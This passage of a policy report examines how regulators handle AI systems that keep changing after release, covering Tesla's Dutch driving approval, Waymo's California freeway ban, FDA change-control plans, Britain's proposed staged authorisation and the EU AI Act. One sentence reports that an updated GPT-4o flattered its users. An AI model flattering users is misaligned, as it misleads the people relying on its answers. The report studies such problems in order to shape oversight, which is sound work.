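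EU law has a special approval route for technology that does not fit existing vehicle rules. The manufacturer must explain why the rules do not fit and present test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as they require. A national authority can then provisionally approve the vehicle for its own country, and other countries may accept that approval. Denmark was the fourth EU country to clear Tesla's system, according to AUTO BILD's *Teslas dürfen hochautomatisiert Dänemark durchfahren*. Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Member states may vote on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. If the EU refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

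Tesla had given the RDW safety statistics that it had published itself. Independent researchers told Reuters that these figures amounted to misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Such figures can mislead if a company compares new cars with a national average that includes old ones, or motorway miles with miles on all roads. They can also make a supervised system look safer than it is, because when an attentive driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the mile still counts as a safe one for the software.

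The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had tested the cars itself (Nieuws.nl, *RDW*, 2026). The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). The RDW's own tests are a good answer to the charge that it simply accepted Tesla's numbers, but they cannot replace statistics from millions of kilometres, because no authority's test drivers can cover enough distance to measure rare crashes. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) later described internal emails in which Tesla pressured the RDW during its review. The emails don't show that the decision was wrong, but they strengthen the case for publishing the tests behind it.

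Under approval by version, even a change in November that made the car more cautious went through the regulator. Until then, the software could exceed speed limits by up to 50%. Tesla asked to cut the margin to 10%, and the RDW approved this with other changes, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old margin would allow 75 km/h and the new one 55. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 75 km/h needs about 1.9 times the distance of one at 55. The old margin had passed the original review, so a regulator that examines a version before release can still fail to object to something it should.

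American regulators dealt with a similar problem after release. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with an earlier version of the software after NHTSA raised concerns that included speeding and unlawful behaviour at junctions. Tesla could change the software quickly through an update over the internet, but customers had already been driving with the fault on public roads.

By 1 December 2026, the RDW had recorded no relevant incidents that required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about Tesla's system with a driver watching, but it is little evidence of how the software would drive alone, since drivers may have corrected its mistakes before they became incidents.

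### Moving up and down the permit stages

California lets a company remove human supervision in steps. The first permit allows testing on public roads with a trained safety driver who can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows deployment to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

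To move up, a company must describe where its cars can drive and certify that it has tested them in conditions like those. It also needs a plan for dealing with police and emergency crews, and a link for staff to communicate with a car. For deployment, it must certify that its test results show the cars are safe for public roads. During testing, it reports crashes, miles driven and each time the software disengaged or a safety driver took over. These takeovers are a poor basis for comparing companies, because one that tests on difficult streets and tells its drivers to step in early will look worse than a careless rival on easy roads.

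The EU has limited the number of driverless vehicles as well as where they can operate. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 vehicles a year of each driverless type under a special scheme. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for cars that park themselves. While parking, these cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cross their path. The Commission therefore relaxed the limit first where a car can usually stop in time. A cap reduces the harm a bad software version can do, but it also slows the collection of evidence that could justify lifting it.

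A company can also lose permits and have to return to an earlier stage of testing. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it keep its permit to test with safety drivers. It did so partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology, which a regulator that relies on a company's own evidence has to treat almost as seriously as the crash.

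### The order against Waymo

The restrictions on Waymo in November 2026 were narrower. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV restricted both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, so Waymo could not continue driverless freeway trips as tests either.

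Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not apply, and said it would evaluate its performance. The California halt was the second to its freeway rides there that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo continued to offer rides on city streets. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

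By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. If that comparison is right, keeping the cars off freeways could cause injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

The DMV still had good reasons to act. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from slower streets. Road workers on foot are especially vulnerable to a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed. Most importantly, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions, so the examples the fleet had already collected had not been enough to fix the problem. Because the three cars ran the same software, their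 incursions are stronger evidence of one fault that any car in the fleet might repeat than of three separate faults.

The order could be narrow because the permit distinguishes between kinds of road. California removed freeways from Waymo's permit but left streets on it, without having to decide whether Waymo was safe in general. A regulator could similarly restrict an AI system that had separate permissions for separate jobs, but only if the regulator could tell which job the system was doing.

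Waymo also faced recalls. A recall of driving software usually means sending the fleet a corrected version. Until that version is ready, a company can reduce the danger only by limiting where, when or how its cars drive.

### Enough miles for a fleet, too few for a version

A rough calculation shows why Waymo can measure its overall record fairly precisely. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 194. Chance could plausibly move that number up or down by about 28, so the true reduction would probably lie between 79% and 85%. Errors in the comparison with human drivers would affect this estimate more than chance would.

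If the fleet drives five million miles a week and each version lasts four weeks, one version covers 20 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have 80 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 14. That is still enough data to show that the version is safer than human drivers, but not whether it is safer than the previous version. If an update made injury crashes 50% more common, the count would rise from about 14 to about 22, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

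Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles for American drivers, so the expected number in 20 million miles is about a quarter of a death. By the rule of three, a version would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers. At five million miles a week, that takes nearly a year, during which the company would have replaced the version about twelve times. Combining the miles of all twelve versions makes sense only if the later ones are at least as safe as the earlier ones, which the regulator is still trying to establish.

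Regulators can learn faster from events that come before crashes, such as near misses and tailgating. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If someone picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, this measurement would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time.

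Near misses happen often enough to compare one software version with the next within weeks, and the UN rules already require companies to monitor their cars in use. But such measurements reveal only the dangers they were designed to detect. For example, a new version could keep a longer distance from other cars and still drive into a lane closed by cones.

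## Medical software with pre-agreed changes and proposed provisional licences

Tesla had to ask the Dutch vehicle authority before it could lower its cars' speed margin. In the United States, a company that makes medical software can sometimes avoid asking again, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes together with the product. The company describes those changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself. But each plan is for a product with a stated medical use, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one for a system that might learn any job in a hospital.

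### How the FDA moved beyond locked algorithms

The FDA traditionally approved AI devices as "locked", or frozen, models. A company that retrained its model in a way that could significantly affect safety had to apply again. This kept untested changes away from patients, but it could leave a hospital with a model that worked badly there. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sepsis-prediction model, made by the software company Epic, that performed much worse in a new hospital than first reported.

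In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed agreeing some changes in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the agency then issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025.

The guidance is only advice, but the law behind it sets limits. A change must keep the device within its intended use, and the device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If a company makes a significant change that its plan doesn't cover, or skips a test that the plan requires, it will probably need a new application. The FDA can even seize the device. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application, so a company couldn't let its software loosen the plan's limits as it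 learns.

The law also guards against gradual change from one product to the next. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the new device must be compared with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, unless the FDA has since reviewed a version changed under the plan in a later application.

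### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins by describing the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining the model on data from more patients, accepting images from another make of scanner or adding the patient's age as an input.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, what results a new version must achieve and how users will hear about it. The company must test each version on data from patients who were not in the training data. If a version fails and the company cannot fix the cause, it must record the failure and not release that version.

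The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows why the combination matters. Each of its changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the updated model flattered users.

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, went through this process with real thresholds. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a neural network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

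Both versions examined scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 whom the software identified, and specificity is the share of the other 217 whom it correctly cleared.

| Measure | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by as much as ten percentage points. It used a test with about a one-in-twenty chance of passing a version that was exactly ten points worse. Both figures rose, so version 2 passed comfortably.

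The improvement was small. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, accept that chance could explain the difference. Version 2 also did no better at finding the disease in patients whose lungs still worked well. Both versions caught only 11.8% of these cases. But the plan required only that a new version not be much worse than the original, and the study supports that.

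These tests suit occasional updates better than nightly ones. Because small losses can add up, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If a system produced a version ten points worse every night, about 18 of these versions would pass Fibresolve's test in a year.

A company that updated nightly would soon run short of test patients too. Surgical tissue was available to help confirm the diagnosis for 284 of Fibresolve's 300 patients, and no hospital can supply a new group like that every day. If the company tested every update on the same 300 patients, it would gradually favour versions that happened to suit them.

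### Automatic updates and local versions

The guidance covers what the FDA calls "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically and no person reviews each change. The agency says it will consider such plans but that they are more complex. It suggests that companies set clear limits on what an automatic update can alter and discuss the idea with the agency before applying. The plan should also say how often updates are expected, which could range from once a year or less to continuously.

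Each change must still pass the plan's tests before it reaches patients. A heart monitor could retrain itself overnight, run a fixed set of tests and install the new weights only if it passed. It couldn't realistically adjust its weights during a patient's treatment unless the tests ran equally fast. The company would also have to keep the device's label accurate and give new versions new identifiers, which would be awkward with hundreds of versions a year. The FDA also asks companies whether they have a plan for rolling back changes, but it doesn't say how quickly they should do so.

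The FDA has allowed for continual learning, but companies have not yet shown that they can do it safely. The well-documented cases so far are frozen models that companies update from time to time. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described FDA-approved models as locked, and Fibresolve's plan was for a locked device. In the FDA's invented examples, the manufacturer makes and tests each change before releasing it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey from July 2026, still calls clinical systems that improve themselves an "aspirational frontier".

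A plan may also let a product change differently in different hospitals, if the company explains which local conditions justify this. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that recommends ventilator settings learns to do better for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. When the company has to use a different method for deciding which settings were correct, it needs a new application, even though the plan covered the change itself.

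Wu and colleagues tested how much local retraining could help. They trained each model to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then tested it on patients from the other two. They scored the models on the same scale as the near-crash measurements for cars, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After retraining on 5,000 Beth Israel images, it scored 0.883 there, but its score on NIH patients fell from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the average score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered the average at the original one by 0.176.

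This is a reason not to simply pass what one of Sutskever's trainee doctors learns at a hospital to the copies at all the others. A copy that had learned at Beth Israel would work better there but might work worse elsewhere. However, the researchers retrained each model only on the new hospital's images, and mixing in some images from the first hospital might have prevented much of the loss. The experiment therefore shows that a model can easily lose accuracy at its first hospital, but not whether a single model could serve all three well.

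Separate local versions would avoid the forgetting, but each would need its own tests. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) allows for local and automatic changes in principle, provided that the plan is "focused and bounded" and stays within the original intended use. Some countries may not accept such plans at all. The EU handles continual learning in medical software through its AI Act, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out. The Act has a similar rule on changes determined in advance.

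### How often companies use plans

Before plans for pre-agreed changes became common, companies rarely retrained their approved models. Wu and colleagues reviewed 567 FDA approvals, most of them from before October 2022, and grouped them into 416 separate devices. They counted a new approval as an update if it came from the same manufacturer, was in the same product category and used the company's earlier AI device as its basis for comparison.

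By that count, companies had updated 101 devices but reported retraining only six on new data. They gave few details, and one said only that it had retrained its algorithm on "a larger database". Fifty-five of the updated devices had gained a new task. For example, a fracture detector that began with wrists later covered ankles and elbows. The typical gap between approvals was 17 months.

The true number is probably higher. Another 22 devices had changes to the model that their makers did not fully explain, and some of those changes may have involved retraining. The method also misses any change too minor to need a new approval. Still, the pattern suggests that companies had a stronger reason to seek approval for a feature they could advertise than for better performance at the same task.

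Pre-agreed change plans remove some of the paperwork, but most companies still don't use them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The consultancy Innolitics lists 295 AI clearances for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* cites Innolitics as saying that 10.2% had plans, which would be about 30 devices. The share may therefore have fallen while the number stayed about the same, although the two counts may have selected devices differently.

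Patryk Dabek and colleagues called the low use of plans a "missed opportunity" in a research letter on devices from 2023 to 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Wu and colleagues had offered a likely explanation a few years into the FDA's work on plans: a company with a plan still has to collect data, test each version and document the results, and those tasks account for much of the cost. A plan is most valuable to a company that expects to update often, and few makers of medical AI have worked that way.

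### Learner plates for medical AI in Britain

The UK may try a different approach. In September 2025, its medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, announced an independent commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Because respondents chose to take part, this shows discontent among people who follow the subject more than among the public.

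The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, a government announcement, compares this to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. New models would first go into use under close supervision and tight restrictions. Those that proved safe and worked well with real patients could then receive fuller authorisation.

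HTN reports that the first stage would involve healthcare providers that could demonstrate enough "AI readiness", with extra risk controls and evidence collection. The commission also recommends monitoring products in real use throughout their lives, according to the Royal College of Radiologists (2026). The commission cites adaptive devices as a reason for reform because it expects that identifying and checking all their changes before sale will become increasingly impractical for regulators.

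The commission can only advise, and the MHRA would have to turn these ideas into detailed rules. When the agency published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), it promised a separate response from across government. At that point, staged authorisation was only a recommendation, and no company could apply for it.

Suppose that, in the early stage, three hospitals use software that decides which patients with chest pain need urgent treatment, and a doctor checks every decision. If the software makes no dangerous mistakes with 3,000 patients, the MHRA could let the doctors check fewer decisions.

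If the software updated its weights every night for 100 days, however, each version would have been used on only 30 of those patients. The MHRA would have reassuring evidence about the hospitals' supervision but very weak evidence about the version that was about to operate without it.

Learner drivers also change as they practise, but examiners still grant them full licences because they know from long experience that people who pass the test usually go on driving at least as well as they did that day. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that keep learning. The MHRA could begin to gain it during the early stage by allowing some learning under supervision and recording how often updates make a system worse. Until such a record exists, it would make sense to freeze the model before moving it to a fuller authorisation.

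The hospitals would also need to record the software's answer before the doctor corrected it. Otherwise, as with Tesla's supervised driving, a good supervisor can make a poor system look safe.

### Whether hospitals would notice a decline

Both approaches rely on someone noticing when a product gets worse. Wu and colleagues point out that the FDA does not require monitoring after sale for devices it clears as equivalent to existing ones, so nobody may learn how a model performs on new groups of patients. The agency expects companies with change plans to watch for harm and falling performance. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, it is still developing new ways to evaluate performance in real use.

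In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) objects that the FDA's guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time. Chakraborty simulated a year's use of a model that predicts patients' risk. The model's score for ranking patients from low to high risk stayed at about 0.83 throughout, but after the fourth month the average error in its predicted risks rose from 2 to 12 percentage points. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem, but one that also checked the predicted risks would have detected it by the sixth month.

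The example is artificial, but the distinction can affect patients' treatment. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics when the predicted risk of sepsis is above 10%. If the software starts to predict 5% for patients whose real risk is 15%, those patients won't get antibiotics, even if the software still ranks their risk correctly relative to other patients.

Chakraborty proposes that regulators set limits on this kind of error, and on the average harm in the worst 5% of cases, and check continually that they are met. That would give the FDA a clearer standard, but hospitals would need enough patients to apply it. If a model estimates a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 should fall ill, and the number will usually be between 80 and 120. A hospital that counted 130 would have good reason to investigate. With only 100 patients, about 10 should fall ill, and 13 could easily be due to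 chance. A small hospital with its own local version of a model could wait months before it had enough cases to see a problem.

Hospitals may also wait a long time to find out whether a prediction was right, and some have nobody whose job is to check. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that good rules must come with trustworthy local institutions for evaluating and deploying AI. The British commission suggests limiting early use to well-prepared hospitals. This would help at first, but the evidence would come from the hospitals best able to catch mistakes and might not predict what happens elsewhere.

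The MHRA has explored some of these problems in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies work through difficulties with a product under the regulator's supervision. The first group, chosen in December 2024, included Newton's Tree, which makes software for monitoring other companies' AI in hospitals, and Philips, with a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Products in the sandbox do not receive approval by taking part. For learning systems, the sandbox is useful mainly because the regulator can check whether a hospital's monitoring detects drift before the regulator has to rely on it.

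### Patients as test subjects

A system that learns while treating patients would also make them part of an experiment. Suppose it uses treatment A, which helps 60% of patients, and has never tried treatment B, which would help 70%. For every 100 patients who receive A, about ten fewer are helped than would have been with B. Computer scientists call the total of such losses regret. To reduce it, the system has to give B to some patients before it has good evidence that B is better, and in many other cases the untried treatment will turn out to be worse.

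Doctors face the same problem and usually address it with a clinical trial. Patients agree to take part, an ethics committee approves the plan, and researchers can stop the trial early if one treatment does harm. A system that experimented a little with every patient could avoid all three protections without anyone deciding to drop them. The UK's Health Research Authority (2026) has asked for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research, and the answer would largely determine which protections apply.

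Chakraborty accepts that reducing regret could encourage unethical experiments, and suggests restricting what a system may try and counting harm to patients more heavily than missed benefits. For example, a hospital could let the system choose only between treatments its doctors already consider equally reasonable. That would protect patients fairly well, but it would also stop the system from discovering that an unpopular treatment was best.

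A system could instead learn only from the choices that doctors make anyway. This avoids deliberate experiments but makes what the system learns less reliable. If doctors give B mainly to their sickest patients, B will seem to work badly even when it is the better drug. A system that updated itself on such results could increasingly favour the wrong treatment.

Patients may accept some learning if hospitals are open about it. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England and the commission's deputy chair, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that patients want to know when AI is in use, want it to support clinicians without replacing them, and want clear accountability. The L-plate comparison is helpful because it makes the system's inexperience visible. But other road users can keep their distance from a learner,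 while a patient in an emergency department may be unable to ask for another doctor.

### A system with no defined medical use

The FDA's whole process starts from a stated use, which is the hardest problem for a general-purpose learner. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker's stated purpose then determines which patients belong in the tests, which mistakes matter and which later changes a plan can include.

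Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples involve software that learns to do something new. In the first, a company retrains an intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. In the second, a company takes software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays and retrains it on the same images to recognise a collapsed lung as well, which it does just as accurately. Both companies need a new application because their plans did not mention the new ability.

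That rule is reasonable for a feeding-tube detector, because doctors might act differently on a prediction than on an alarm, and nobody has yet tested what happens when they do. But the purpose of Sutskever's trainee doctor would be to gain new abilities. The company would either apply again each time the system learned a new task or try to describe its intended use so broadly that one application covered all of medicine.

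A broad description would be very expensive to test. Fibresolve answers one question about one lung disease, and its test needed 300 patients. Testing an AI doctor on 1,000 such questions in the same way would take 300,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses for each version. The company could use fewer patients if it first showed that success at one task was good evidence of success at another. Wu and colleagues' X-ray models lost accuracy just from being moved between hospitals, although they were far simpler than the system Sutskever has in mind.

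Doctors do not need separate approval for each disease. Medical schools examine a sample of what students know, and hospitals then supervise them for years while they take on harder work. This works partly because a doctor who is competent with one illness tends to be sensible about the next, and knows when to ask a specialist. Regulators might come to trust an AI system in the same way, and Britain's staged authorisation is closer to this model than the FDA's plans are. The MHRA would need evidence that the system recognised the limits of its knowledge and continued to do so as it learned.

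A company could also seek approval for a few separate uses at first and request more as evidence accumulated, much as Waymo's permits distinguish between streets and freeways. The software would have to refuse medical tasks outside its current permission, even if it had learned to do them well. Since continual learning could weaken those refusals, the company would do better to enforce the limit outside the model, for instance by controlling which patient records and hospital systems the model could access.

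A general-purpose system could also enter hospitals with much less scrutiny if its maker sold it as an office assistant and claimed no medical use, or offered it only as an adviser to clinicians. Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of some tools whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. That makes sense when the clinician has the time and knowledge to review them. Clinician review gives less protection when the system learns from every case on the ward, because a doctor who checked its advice carefully in January may have stopped checking by June, when the system's weights have changed.

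## European Union product law: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Continual learning is therefore legal in principle, and most systems that do it need no assessment before release. The Act's strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as many medical devices, or safety parts of such products. Others are used for sensitive purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing.

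### Changes the maker plans in advance

The maker of a high-risk system, called the provider in the Act, must complete a conformity assessment before release showing that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

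Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. The exception resembles the change plans for American medical software, but it applies to many kinds of high-risk systems.

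The Act doesn't specify how precise a provider must be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the exception as covering learning from users' behaviour if the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that reading, a provider must state how far the system's behaviour may change, but need not predict each new set of weights, which would be impossible.

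Article 15 adds a duty specifically for developers of learning systems, who must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Suppose equal numbers of equally good applicants come from the north and south of a city, but a hiring tool shortlists 60 northerners and 40 southerners. The employer hires half of each group, 30 and 20. If the tool learns from those hires what a good applicant looks like, northerners will outnumber southerners three to two in its examples, and its next shortlist will probably favour the north too. The southerners it wrongly left out are never hired, so the tool can't learn from their work that it made a mistake.

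The provider could weaken this loop by asking employers to interview a few applicants at random, whatever their scores, and learning from the results. This would use up some of the employers' interviews. The Act leaves the provider to choose a remedy and judge how much is enough.

High-risk systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must give their accuracy and describe any pre-determined changes. The person overseeing a system must be able to stop it safely. Providers can promise all of this more easily for a hiring tool that refines one kind of judgement than for a system that takes on new tasks.

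### One change on each side of the line

CERRE gives the example of hospital software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery. Its provider recalibrates it using a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Because the update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, it is probably not a substantial modification. If the software adjusted itself in this way every night, within limits covered by the first assessment, the same should be true under Article 43(4).

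In a contrasting example, a retailer buys a tool that its provider assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on the duty to have it assessed.

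A continual learner could cross that line without anyone reconfiguring it. Managers might ask the hiring tool about their own staff, and the tool might learn from their reactions how to rank employees. Each manager would have contributed a little, so it would be hard to say who had modified the system.

Many updates fall between these examples. A tool might retrain on the past year's applications and become slightly better for one demographic group and slightly worse for another. The provider could plan for this by promising to keep the tool's shortlisting rates for similarly qualified men and women within five percentage points of each other.

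Checking that promise on live applicants would be difficult. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply each month and the tool shortlists about half. Even if it treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap of more than five percentage points in about one month in six. The provider would do better to run each new version on a fixed set of 5,000 past applications from each group, which a computer can do overnight. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in a set that large. But the method works because the tool always has the same task, choosing whom to interview for a shop job.

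CERRE points to EU guidance under which a provider reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification did not affect. This helps when engineers replace one separate part, but much less when a system changes its weights.

Even a permitted change to one system can cause problems in others that use its output. In CERRE's hospital example, one system uses the surgical risk score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and another uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. After the recalibration, "high risk" describes a different group of patients, so both systems may operate outside the conditions in which their makers tested them. The ward alarm could perform worse even though nobody had changed it. If the score changed every night, the other makers would have to keep retesting their systems, or the first provider would have to keep the score's meaning stable.

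Doctors can be caught out in the same way. *Update Opacity* points out that people learn from experience when to trust a system, and that this knowledge can become outdated when the system changes. It recommends telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, since a notice about every update would overload them. A system that learns nightly should be compared with the version users last heard about, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

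CERRE suggests adding a similar safeguard to the law, with periodic checks on whether many minor updates have added up to a substantial modification. This is notable because CERRE generally wants routine updates to be exempt from new assessments, and its members include Apple and Microsoft.

### Who assesses what

Who is responsible depends on the job, and the table shows who it would be if one company built both a general-purpose model and the system that used it. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out outside assessments. The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The national bodies are mostly market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and in use.

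| What the system does | Who assesses it before release | Who supervises it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts office documents | Nobody | AI Office |
| Screens job applicants | The company | AI Office |
| Identifies people at a distance by their faces | A notified body, unless the company fully applies recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | AI Office |
| Controls safety in a power grid | The company | National authority |
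| Diagnoses patients, as a medical device | Usually a notified body | National authority |
| Keeps people safe around a robot, using a safety function that learns | A notified body | National authority |

The AI Office's role comes partly from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It gives the office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment those systems need before release. This power is too narrow to amount to a licence for advanced AI, because the regulation leaves regulated products to other authorities, and biometric systems are the only other high-risk group that may need a notified body. The Commission must also delegate the assessment work to notified bodies.

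Notified bodies will need a designation for particular technologies. The new list includes a code for AI systems that "learn from their environment", but in a category that excludes generative and general-purpose AI. A general-purpose system that learns after release would more naturally fall under the code for generative AI, or one for emerging technologies, which include AI agents. A notified body might therefore be designated to assess such a system without having shown expertise in continual learning.

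For hiring software, the provider sets the limits on later learning, decides whether those limits are safe, and judges whether each update stays within them. Wider limits mean fewer new assessments, so the provider has a reason to set them generously. Supervisors can demand evidence and order corrections, but by then the system may already have rejected applicants. The Commission can use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to require outside assessment for such systems. It would have good reason to do so if evidence showed that providers were setting very loose limits.

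The Act relies heavily on post-market monitoring to catch problems the first assessment missed. Its preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls monitoring key to addressing the risks of systems that keep learning. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems, correct any system that no longer complies, and report serious incidents.

### General-purpose models that change after release

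Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which developers use to build chatbots, hiring tools and other systems. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce serious risks. The AI Office supervises compliance, but providers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

A general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later versions with. CERRE concludes that the test for substantial modification cannot apply to such systems in the same way. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another organisation can become a model's provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

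Under the guidelines, a modification is significant, as a rough guide, if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a hospital's copy learned every night, using a millionth of that original amount each time, it would take more than 900 years to reach a third. The copy could become very different within a year and still be far below the threshold.

A voluntary code of practice covers the most capable models more closely. A company that signs it reports to the AI Office on its model's systemic risks, and updates the report if a material change undermines the conclusion that those risks are acceptable. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

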